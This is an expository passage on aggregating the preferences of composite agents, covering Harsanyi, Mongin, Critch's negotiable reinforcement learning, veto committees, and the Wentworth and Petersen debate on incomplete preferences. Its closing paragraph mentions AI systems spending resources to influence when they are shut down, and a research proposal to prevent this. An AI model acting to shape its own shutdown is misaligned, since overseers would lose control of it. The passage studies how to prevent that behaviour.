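If we only want to describe what a composite agent chooses, the parts' utilities have to represent the parts' preferences over lotteries, but they don't have to measure welfare. The objection matters when we ask whether the person treats Rest well. Half-and-half gives Rest half of the available rest, yet Rest's utility for it is 3 out of 8 rather than 4. This may mean that a short rest isn't much use, or that Rest likes to gamble. In the second case, the person would be turning down a good compromise partly because of Rest's taste for risk.

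### Where the weights come from

The theorem implies that suitable weights exist but doesn't specify them. Doubling all of Rest's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but the unweighted totals become 10 for working, 16 for resting and 10 for half-and-half, so the person rests instead of working. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until we decide how the parts' scales compare. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

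Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of welfare. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it presupposes that we can compare one person's welfare with another's. It is also less compelling within a mind than between people, since caring more about one's work than about one's rest doesn't seem unjust.

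The philosopher John Broome proposed working in the other direction. As Nebel explains it, we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, and the theorem turns these judgements into a comparison of their utilities. Harsanyi similarly held that anyone who satisfies the assumptions acts as if they could compare people's utilities, whether or not they have good evidence for the comparison. In the evening example, a person who finds working and resting equally good must weight Work's and Rest's utilities in the ratio of 4 to 5, so one unit of Rest's utility counts for as much as 1.25 units of Work's.

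A weighted sum of the parts' utilities works well for an agent that already makes consistent choices, because an observer can infer the weights from those choices. It doesn't help agents that are still deciding whether to merge into one, since they have made no joint choices from which to infer the weights.

### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, who with Lee and Kondor proposed representing agents as probability distributions, thinks that weighted sums are too inflexible for such a merger. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If there are ten cakes, Alice gets a of them and her weight is w, the merged agent's utility is

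wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a.

The merged agent gives everything to Alice if w is above one half and to Bob if w is below it. At exactly one half, it is indifferent among all divisions, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might want an agent that values fairness between them, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities doesn't. Ngo mentions that Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom for similar reasons.

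One commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken the assumption of linear utility seriously. An agent whose utility is proportional to cake doesn't mind getting all or nothing if the average is high enough. Suppose Alice and Bob share ingredients that would make ten cakes for one of them but eleven for the other, who is easier to bake for, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. Before they find out which, each can expect 5.25 cakes from an even split of the ingredients and 5.5 if everything goes to the easier one, so both should welcome the gamble. If extra cake is instead worth less the more they have, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities does divide the cake. With square-root utilities and ten cakes, equal weights give them five each, and a weight of 2/3 for Alice gives her eight and Bob two.

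Another commenter, considering a merger of two AI systems, argued that every efficient merger maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The merged agent should bring its members to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results in which neither can do better without the other doing worse. Otherwise they could agree on a merger that both prefer. Since the members can toss coins to choose between any two plans, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a shape with no dents. We can draw a straight line through any point on the frontier so that the whole shape lies on one side, and the line's slope gives the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum. This argument assumes that the members satisfy independence and that the merger is efficient, but not that the merged agent satisfies independence.

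If the frontier is curved at the chosen point, only that point maximises the weighted sum. If it is flat there, many points tie, and the members can toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become. The frontier for the evening is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 8), and a fair coin toss between its ends gives the midpoint, (5, 4), in expected utility. Half-and-half gives only (4, 3), which is wasteful because both members expect more from the coin toss.

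Ngo agreed with the first commenter's points but said that the approach breaks down when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob have reasons to lie about how easy they are to bake for, and whoever learns that they will get no cake has a strong incentive to back out. Ngo answered the second commenter with the example of a marriage. If the spouses are responsible for different decisions and can't always confer, some of those decisions will clash, which is inefficient. They could reach the frontier if one of them decided everything and gave due weight to the other's interests. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, so couples put up with some inefficiency, as democratic countries do.

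The commenters have shown that the cake example isn't a counterexample to adding up utilities. The all-or-nothing divisions look unfair mainly because real people value a first cake more than a tenth, while Alice and Bob by assumption do not. But the commenters assume that the members will stick to the merger, and Ngo's marriage example shows why this matters. The simplest way to guarantee an efficient plan is to put a manager in charge, but the members have good reason not to trust one. Harsanyi's theorem has the same limitation, because it describes the choices of a composite agent whose members already cooperate and doesn't explain why Rest would go along with the plan on an evening when the coin toss has favored Work.

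## Parts that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parts agree about probabilities. Suppose Work puts the chance of rain this evening at 80% and Rest puts it at 20%. Neither part cares about the weather, but they could plan to work if it rains and rest if it stays dry. Each part judges this plan by its own forecast, so Work expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 and Rest expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. A fair coin toss between working and resting would give them 5 and 4, so both prefer the plan.

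The person, however, needs a single forecast. Suppose they settle on 50% and weight the parts equally. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. A gamble with a 75% chance of working and a 25% chance of resting is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.75, so the person prefers the gamble. But both parts prefer the plan. Work expects 8 from the plan and 7.5 from the gamble, while Rest expects 6.4 from the plan and 2 from the gamble. The person's preference therefore violates the Pareto condition.

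### No single forecast works

Other weights and forecasts don't help. Half-and-half gives Work 4 and Rest 3. A gamble with a 62.5% chance of working and a 37.5% chance of resting gives Work 6.25 and Rest 3, so only Work cares which of the two it gets. Now suppose the person has two plans to choose from. One is to take the gamble if it rains and half-and-half if it doesn't. The other is to spin a wheel that gives the gamble with a probability of 80% and half-and-half otherwise. Rest is indifferent between the plans, because it expects 3 either way. Work is indifferent too, because it puts the chance of rain at 80%. By Pareto indifference, the person must also be indifferent. If Work has any weight, this is possible only if the person puts the chance of rain at 80% as well.

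The same argument applies to Rest. A gamble with a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of resting is worth 4 to Work, the same as half-and-half, but 4.8 to Rest. So if Rest has any weight, the person must put the chance of rain at 20%. The person can't hold both forecasts, so they have to give one of the parts no weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979, and Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish published a two-person version in 1989. Mongin proved it for parts that satisfy Savage's axioms in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). If the composite agent also satisfies the axioms and shares every strict preference that all its parts hold, then under some technical conditions one part is a dictator, meaning that the composite adopts that part's probabilities or utilities. If the composite must also side with any part that has a preference when the others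 are indifferent, no composite can meet all the conditions. In the evening example, a person who adopts Work's utilities and forecast never goes against a preference that both parts share, but ignores Rest's preferences even when Work is indifferent.

If Work and Rest had the same utility function, the person could average their forecasts without ever overruling both. Mongin's proof requires events that we can divide into ever smaller ones, but his later *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* extended the analysis to finite sets of states. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* allowed the value of a prize to depend on the state of the world, as the value of an umbrella depends on rain, and still found that two agents can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

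An agent that maximises expected utility can be a compromise between its parts if they share the same beliefs. When their beliefs differ, an expected-utility maximiser that respects every preference they all hold must in general follow a single part, which is in effect its manager. To avoid having such a manager, the agent must sometimes act against a preference that all its parts hold, or give up maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function.

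### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think overruling all the parts is sometimes reasonable. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Fighting is worth the risk only for someone whose chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer the duel.

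If the men agreed about who was likely to win, their expected utilities from fighting would always add to −4, so at least one of them would back down. They agree to fight only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about which outcome is better. The Pareto condition would nevertheless require a society of these two men to prefer the duel.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to destroy it. The rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. In a similar example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favour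 a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

Mongin argues against counting these agreements because an observer who decides for a group needs reasons, and a bare preference isn't one. The observer has to look at why the members prefer the bridge, and finds that their reasons contradict each other. This doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

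Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two agents assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. The plan to work if it rains and rest if it doesn't is one example.

### Averaging the beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options for which all the parts agree on the probability of every outcome. If all the parts are indifferent between two such options, the composite must be indifferent too. The restricted condition holds exactly when the composite's utility function is a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the parts' probabilities, with the weights on the probabilities adding up to one.

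Surprisingly, this condition determines the composite's probabilities even for events on which the parts disagree. The proof starts with events to which every part gives an even chance. Each part is indifferent between betting on such an event and making the same bet against it, so the composite must be indifferent too, and therefore also gives the event an even chance. Because events can be divided as finely as we like, Gilboa and colleagues can extend this to all other events and show that the composite's probability for an event is a linear function of the parts' probabilities for it. They then get the composite's utilities by applying Harsanyi's theorem to the options whose probabilities the parts agree on.

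A part's beliefs and utilities can have different weights, so the person could rely mostly on Work's forecasts while caring more about Rest's wishes. As in Harsanyi's theorem, we need stronger conditions to exclude negative weights or a dictator.

With equal weights throughout, if each duellist is 85% confident of winning, their composite gives each an even chance. It expects each to get −2 from the duel, so it prefers peace. For the same reason, the person with the free evening turns down a plan that both parts want. Gilboa and colleagues cite a similar case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but their average utilities and average probabilities favour another. Raiffa thought it right to follow the averages.

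Averaging the parts' probabilities can give a badly wrong answer if the parts have different information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in secret and put it back. One ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball will think there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since that requires the other person to have drawn white too. Someone who draws a black ball will put the chance at 90%. If both people report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even, but the average of their probabilities is still 10%.

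Restricting the Pareto condition to agreed probabilities doesn't avoid this problem, because the two people agree on the 10% probability. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can force society to go against what everyone would prefer if they shared their information. It argues that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to combine their information first.

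The restriction may also exclude too much. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) counts a unanimous preference if some shared belief would also give everyone that preference. No shared belief does this for the duel. None makes both Work and Rest prefer the rain plan to a fair coin either, because Work would have to think rain more likely than not and Rest less likely than not. But both would prefer the rain plan to half-and-half if they shared any forecast of rain between 40% and 62.5%, so that preference counts even though their actual forecasts are further apart.

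### Parts without exact probabilities

Perhaps the impossibility arises because the theory requires exact probabilities and complete preferences. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, an agent has a set of probabilities it considers plausible. It finds one option at least as good as another only if the first option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Otherwise it may leave the two unranked, which violates completeness.

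Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) also attribute the impossibility to spurious unanimity. They proved a theorem about Bewley's agents, which Nakamura (2025) summarises in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* By this theorem, the composite satisfies the full Pareto condition only if every probability it considers plausible is also plausible to each part with positive weight. Suppose Work thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 80%, and Rest thinks it is between 20% and 60%. The person can then respect both parts by considering only forecasts between 50% and 60%. If the two ranges didn't overlap, the person would have to ignore one part.

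Nakamura shows that this solution is fragile. The model lets an agent consider some probabilities more plausible than others by attaching a penalty to each one. The penalty is zero for the most plausible probabilities and grows as they become less plausible. The composite can then give every part some weight only if all the parts share at least one most plausible probability. If Work's best guess is 51% and Rest's is 49%, the person has to ignore one of them, even if each part thinks the other's guess is almost as good as its own. This result doesn't require the composite to satisfy transitivity or independence, so weakening those axioms in this way doesn't remove the difficulty.

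Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider what a composite should conclude when its parts withhold judgement. They require that if no part finds X at least as good as Y, the composite should not do so either. This condition causes trouble even when the parts have the same set of probabilities. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both politicians think the probability of the state that favours Ann is between 20% and 80%.

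Neither Ann nor Bob can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects 10 from the reform at a probability of 80% and Bob expects 10 at 20%. Under the condition, the composite can't conclude it either. Yet the politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a composite that weights them equally has to prefer the status quo. This is spurious unanimity again, since Ann and Bob rely on opposite ends of the same range. Kurata and Nakamura proved that if the parts share a set containing more than one probability, the composite can satisfy the condition only by adopting the utilities of a single part.

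They fix this by applying the condition only where the parts agree about the value of the relevant outcomes. Then, whichever plausible probability we pick from each part, some weighted average of the picks must be plausible to the composite. For example, if Ann thinks a state has a probability of 60% to 80% and Bob thinks it has one of 20% to 30%, the composite can't adopt 80% as its only forecast, because no weighted average of 60% and 30% is that high.

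### Betting with influence

Averaging handles spurious unanimity as an outside referee would. But two agents deciding whether to merge may disagree about the facts, and neither thinks its own forecast is wrong. Each therefore has a reason to reject any merger that gives it less than it could expect from a bet. For this reason, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up fixed weights.

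Critch considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them over a series of steps. They have different utility functions and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, one that lies on the Pareto frontier when each player judges by their own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the machine chooses the decision d with the highest value of

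w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[u₁ | o, a, d] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[u₂ | o, a, d].

Here o stands for everything the machine has observed and a for everything it has done. P₁(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those actions, under player 1's original beliefs, and E₁[u₁ | o, a, d] is the utility that player 1 now expects if the machine chooses d. The machine judges each player's interests by that player's own beliefs. It also multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player originally assigned to the observations, given the machine's actions.

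Suppose Work and Rest start with equal weights. If it rains, Work's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Rest's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.8 and 0.2. Working is now worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and resting 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the person works. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed and the person rests. The rule reproduces the plan both parts wanted.

Critch's proof starts from the argument that efficient mergers maximise a weighted sum. This argument still works when beliefs differ, as long as we calculate each player's expected utility with that player's own probabilities. So a Pareto optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂], evaluated before any observations. Critch then imagines a single agent that thinks a hidden coin has been tossed. With probability w₁, the world works as player 1 believes and only u₁ matters; otherwise it works as player 2 believes and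 only u₂ matters. This agent would choose the same policies. It would update its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player assigned to the observations. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy maximises Harsanyi's fixed sum.

A composite that bets in this way could easily be mistaken for a single agent learning what is right. Critch suggests that if a human mind were roughly such a composite, a shift towards one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

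Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show how much the parties can gain from betting. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A machine with fixed weights can't make this bet, because the colour has no effect on the value of the cake. Whatever the colour, it divides the cake in half if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the person with the greater weight.

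### Good forecasts and good values

Both solutions come to rely more on the beliefs of whichever part predicted better. If the person uses the average of Work's and Rest's probabilities and it rains, then by Bayes' rule the person's forecast for the next day is a mixture of the parts' updated forecasts, with a weight of 0.8 on the part that gave rain the higher probability and 0.2 on the other. The utility weights stay fixed in this averaging composite, whereas in Critch's composite the better forecaster also gains influence over the goals.

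This seems wrong if we think of the composite as someone looking after its parts, since a mistake about the weather is no reason to care less about rest. The shift in weight can also be extreme. If Work and Rest forecast an 80% and a 20% chance of rain every day and it rains for ten days in a row, Work's weight becomes more than a million times Rest's, which almost makes Work the manager of a composite that started without one. A part that gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its influence.

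Betting makes more sense as a contract between independent parties, who can refuse terms that would leave them worse off. Even then, the parties should first exchange their information. Critch's theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Mongin cites a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that agents who start with the same probabilities can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. So the parties must have started with different probabilities. This is easier to believe of two firms than of two parts of one mind, which share much of their evidence and can presumably exchange information.

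The parties also have to keep to the contract, even when the machine turns away from their goals. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simulated grid world in which a machine acts for two parties, called principals. The first principal wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would fail. When moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. When moves could fail, the first one did, and from then on the machine headed for goal 2 and ignored the first principal.

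Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the machine's path to estimate what the losing principal would expect from then on, given that principal's own beliefs. The principal who wanted goal 2 remained optimistic until the machine turned, when the estimate fell sharply. The principal who wanted goal 1 lost all hope after the first failed move. Both had good reason to accept the arrangement at the start, but once the loser's expectations had fallen, that principal would have done better to end it.

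## Committees in which every part has a veto

Critch's contract can leave a part with good reason to quit. A composite agent can avoid this by letting every part block any change it dislikes. Suppose Work and Rest both have such a veto, so that the person changes plans for the evening only if neither part loses and at least one gains. This rules out every change among working, resting and half-and-half. Work blocks any move away from working, and Rest blocks any move away from resting. If the plan is half-and-half, Work blocks a move to resting and Rest blocks a move to working. The parts can agree on a change only if they have a coin, since both prefer a fair toss between working and resting to half-and-half.

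How the person spends the evening therefore depends on what they were going to do anyway. They rest if they start on the sofa and work if they start at the desk. Whoever sets the starting point has much of the influence a manager would have, even though the committee has no manager.

### Gaps in preference

This person's preferences between working and resting are incomplete, because they don't prefer either option but don't find the two equally good. Suppose a bar of chocolate raises Rest's utility for a resting evening from 8 to 9 and makes no difference to Work. If working and resting were equally good, the person would prefer resting with chocolate to working. But Work objects to resting as much as before, so the person has no such preference.

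Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show exactly when tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. They add that the results need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete. In the example, an agent with complete preferences that picks neither side must count both comparisons as ties. Working then ties with both resting and resting plus chocolate, which violates transitivity because resting plus chocolate is better than resting alone.

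The game theorist Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the theorem that economists now usually cite. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

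p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If U contains one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If it contains several, the agent chooses like a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous. Dubra and colleagues' result covers any finite list of outcomes. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) extended it to infinite lists of outcomes for lotteries with finitely many prizes. He also showed that it can fail when there are too many outcomes to fit in even an infinite list.

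The set U is unique apart from changes that affect no decision. For instance, we could add a third part to the evening example, whose utility is the sum of Work's and Rest's. It would approve of everything that Work and Rest both approve of, so the person would choose as before. We therefore can't tell from the preferences how many parts there are, or whether there are any. Leonetti mentions another interpretation, in which U belongs to a single person who is unsure of their future tastes.

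If we drop transitivity and continuity as well, individual members lose their vetoes, but groups can keep them. Leonetti proved that there is then a list of groups such that p is at least as good as q exactly when every group on the list has at least one member who considers p at least as good as q. If there are three members and the list consists of every pair, this is majority rule.

A veto committee and Harsanyi's weighted sum are the two extremes of a more general rule. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) considers a composite agent that satisfies independence and a Pareto condition but may leave options unranked. Under some further conditions, there is a set of acceptable weightings, and the composite ranks one option above another only if every acceptable weighting gives that ranking. Every part has a veto if all weightings are acceptable, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's if only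 one is. A person who accepts every weight for Work between 0.4 and 0.5 would rank both working and resting above half-and-half, but would leave working and resting unranked against each other.

Danan also considers parts that have incomplete preferences themselves, as in a committee of committees. Suppose the composite's ranking of two options may depend only on the parts' utilities for those two. Then the composite can't satisfy both completeness and independence while respecting the parts' shared indifferences, unless it is indifferent between all options. Completeness ensures that the composite has an answer to every decision, and independence ensures that its answers are consistent with each other. Danan suggests using both in turn. The composite first looks for a unanimous verdict and, if there is none, judges each option by the acceptable weights least favourable to it. If all weights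 are acceptable and the parts' scales are comparable, this fallback judges each option by the part that does worst under it. Working and resting then each score 0, half-and-half scores 3 and the coin toss scores 4.

### A committee that nobody can exploit

These theorems start from axioms, while *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) starts from the threat of exploitation. A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent's preferences lead it to accept even though they leave it worse off by its own standards, such as the circular swaps that exploit intransitive preferences. But incomplete preferences need not be circular.

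Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. We can draw an arrow from each pizza to the ones the agent would accept in exchange. Since no path of arrows leads back to its start, nobody can make the agent pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

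Wentworth then notes that if such a diagram has finitely many options, we can place them along several axes so that an arrow leads from A to B exactly when B is at least as high as A on every axis. Each axis is the utility function of one committee member with a veto. The pizza diagram needs two axes, one for a member who wants pepperoni and one for a member who wants mushrooms. So any agent that avoids circular preferences chooses as if it were a veto committee.

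The argument also covers agents whose preferences depend on their history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as two different states, and the traveller can't exchange one for the other. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. The traders would never unanimously agree to redistribute it, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth hypothesises that humans behave roughly like such committees, and would bet that a complete scan of a brain would look more like several negotiating optimisers than like one.

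The representation is weak evidence for that bet, because an undivided person who likes to keep what they have would refuse the same swaps. Leonetti notes that economists have traced incomplete preferences to this kind of bias. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* objected that weak-willed people seem to contain groups of parts that pull against each other, with no rule of unanimity. Another replied that we need to count only the parts strong enough to block a given decision. That makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because we would be identifying the members by what they block.

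### Why the members might sign a contract

Wentworth later changed sides, persuaded by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that the members of a veto committee would do better to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this with themselves, John and David, choosing a pizza together:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
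| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers, each to replace their current pizza with a random other one, and either of them can refuse. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. So John blocks a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. We can't treat the pairs they disagree about as ties. If mushroom were as good as anchovy, and anchovy as good as pepperoni, then mushroom would be as good as pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

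In the contract, John promises to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. David could still end up worse off if the second kind of swap comes up more often than the first. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let each promise take effect only with a certain probability, chosen so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

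To see this in numbers, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. Their chances of ending up with each pizza, out of 64, are then:

| Final pizza | No contract | Both promises certain | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

In the last column, John's promise always takes effect and David's takes effect with probability 2/3. Overall, the probability of mushroom falls by 3/64, the probability of pepperoni rises by 3/64, and no other probability changes. John and David each gain 3/64 of a unit of expected utility. If both promises always took effect, David would still gain slightly with the utilities in the table, but would lose if anchovy were worth 3.9 to David instead of 3. The randomised contract helps both of them however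 much David likes anchovy, because it doesn't change the probability of getting anchovy.

The same trick works whenever a committee prefers B to A and has no preference between some third option C and either of them, provided all the relevant offers can come up. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. They show that if there is no such triple, we can treat every missing preference as a tie, so a utility function describes the committee. They conclude that only a utility maximiser has no reason to sign a further contract.

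The committee has no preferences among the three original evenings, so they contain no such triple. Giving the parts a coin creates one, because the committee prefers the coin toss to half-and-half but does not rank working against either.

The utility function in this argument ranks only the toppings, so a committee that signs the agreement need not satisfy the independence axiom. One commenter suggested that commitments might restore completeness but sacrifice independence. Wentworth replied that the idea was worth investigating but that he had not looked into it much.

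### What the contract takes for granted

John and David need similar expectations about which offers will come up. If David thinks anchovy will rarely be offered, he will see almost no value in John's promise, and there may be no probabilities that both accept. Wentworth and Lorell point out that they could instead bet on which offers will come up, much as the players in Critch's model do.

The gain also exists only on average. In some cases the contract replaces a mushroom pizza with an anchovy one, and in others it replaces an anchovy pizza with a pepperoni one, but it never replaces mushroom with pepperoni in a single case. The committee has no preference between the two pizzas in either swap. An agent might therefore refuse to sign, because refusing can never leave it with a pizza it likes less than the one the contract would have brought. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*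 rejects this reasoning and argues that an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. John and David must prefer the contract if they maximise expected utility, because each expects more utility from it.

Some choices can't be reversed. One commenter imagined John and David on a desert island, waiting for a boat that can rescue only one of them. Each would veto the other's rescue, and no later trade could compensate the one left behind. In terms of the pizza example, the offers that would even things out have zero probability. Wentworth accepted that in such a case the argument shows only that a committee loses nothing by completing its preferences.

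Somebody also has to enforce the contract. Suppose John and David have mushroom and the last of the three offers is anchovy. Accepting it would take John from 2 to 1, with no further chance of pepperoni, so he would want to break the promise. Another commenter added that contracts cost something to write, and that economists have proved that rational traders with private information can't always reach an efficient deal.

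Wentworth and Lorell point out the oddest feature of their own model. John and David compare only the two pizzas when they judge an offer, ignoring what may come later, yet they consider only later offers when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a far-sighted designer builds a short-sighted agent, or if evolution does the equivalent, but it is strange for the same negotiators to do both.

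### Looking ahead instead of signing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this last point in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. Thornley argued that the argument shows only that it is wasteful to handle incomplete preferences by refusing any swap that scores worse on some utility function at that moment. Under Thornley's alternative, the *Caprice Rule*, the agent considers every sequence of trades open to it and rejects a sequence if another would end in something at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest.

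Suppose an agent with John's and David's utility functions has mushroom, and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Both functions rank pepperoni above mushroom, so the agent accepts the anchovy rather than keep the mushroom. It can then keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. It avoids the waste without a contract, and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. The rule also makes an agent that gave up pepperoni for anchovy refuse a later swap to mushroom, since it could have kept the pepperoni.

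According to Thornley, an agent that doesn't foresee the later trades doesn't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. The agent is like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth answered that most agents think about the future but don't know which offers they will get, and that Thornley's small decision trees don't show this. Thornley replied that the agent can treat its prospects as lotteries. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking anchovy now is a lottery that yields pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is a mistake.

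Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into theorems. Petersen distinguishes *forcing* money pumps, in which the agent's preferences require every step, from *non-forcing* ones, in which they only permit the agent to end up worse off, for instance because it picks arbitrarily between options it can't rank. Even a short-sighted agent with incomplete preferences avoids every forcing pump if it has full information about its immediate choices and no circle of options, each at least as good as the one before, includes a strict preference.

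Avoiding the non-forcing pumps requires foresight and a better rule. Petersen starts from a rule proposed in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option worse than another available one, then any option exactly as good as one already eliminated. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-break for an agent partway through a plan. The agent may not choose a plan that, from an earlier point of view, was worse than another it still finds acceptable. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the resulting rule and works backwards from the end of the decision tree never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result allows for chance events and doesn't depend on the size of the tree, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint.

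### Whether the gaps survive

Wentworth read the proofs and, a couple of months later, raised a different objection. An agent that picks a plan and sticks to it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. On this view, Petersen's rule closes all the gaps at once instead of keeping them open. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may well go to the water next time.

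No single utility function can describe such an agent's choices across different sets of options. Suppose a person can work, work with coffee, or rest, and prefers working with coffee to working without it. They never choose plain working, but sometimes work with coffee and sometimes rest, so a utility function would have to rate those two equally. If we replace plain working with resting with chocolate, which the person prefers to plain resting, the function predicts that they will always choose the chocolate. But a person whose preferences don't rank working with coffee against resting may still choose to work with coffee.

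When an unforeseen option appears, a person's past choices can sometimes settle a decision between options they can't rank. If the person turns down working with coffee in order to rest, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to switch to plain working, they must keep resting under Petersen's rule, because they could have had something better than plain working. This holds even though they can't rank resting against plain working. But Petersen proved that, in decisions without chance events, past choices can never settle the choice between the best options of different groups if every option is ranked against the others in its group and against none outside it.

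The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they won't spend resources to influence the timing. Wentworth wanted to know whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule would still act without such a preference, and the exchange didn't settle this. Petersen had not yet combined the rule with the rest of Thornley's proposal.

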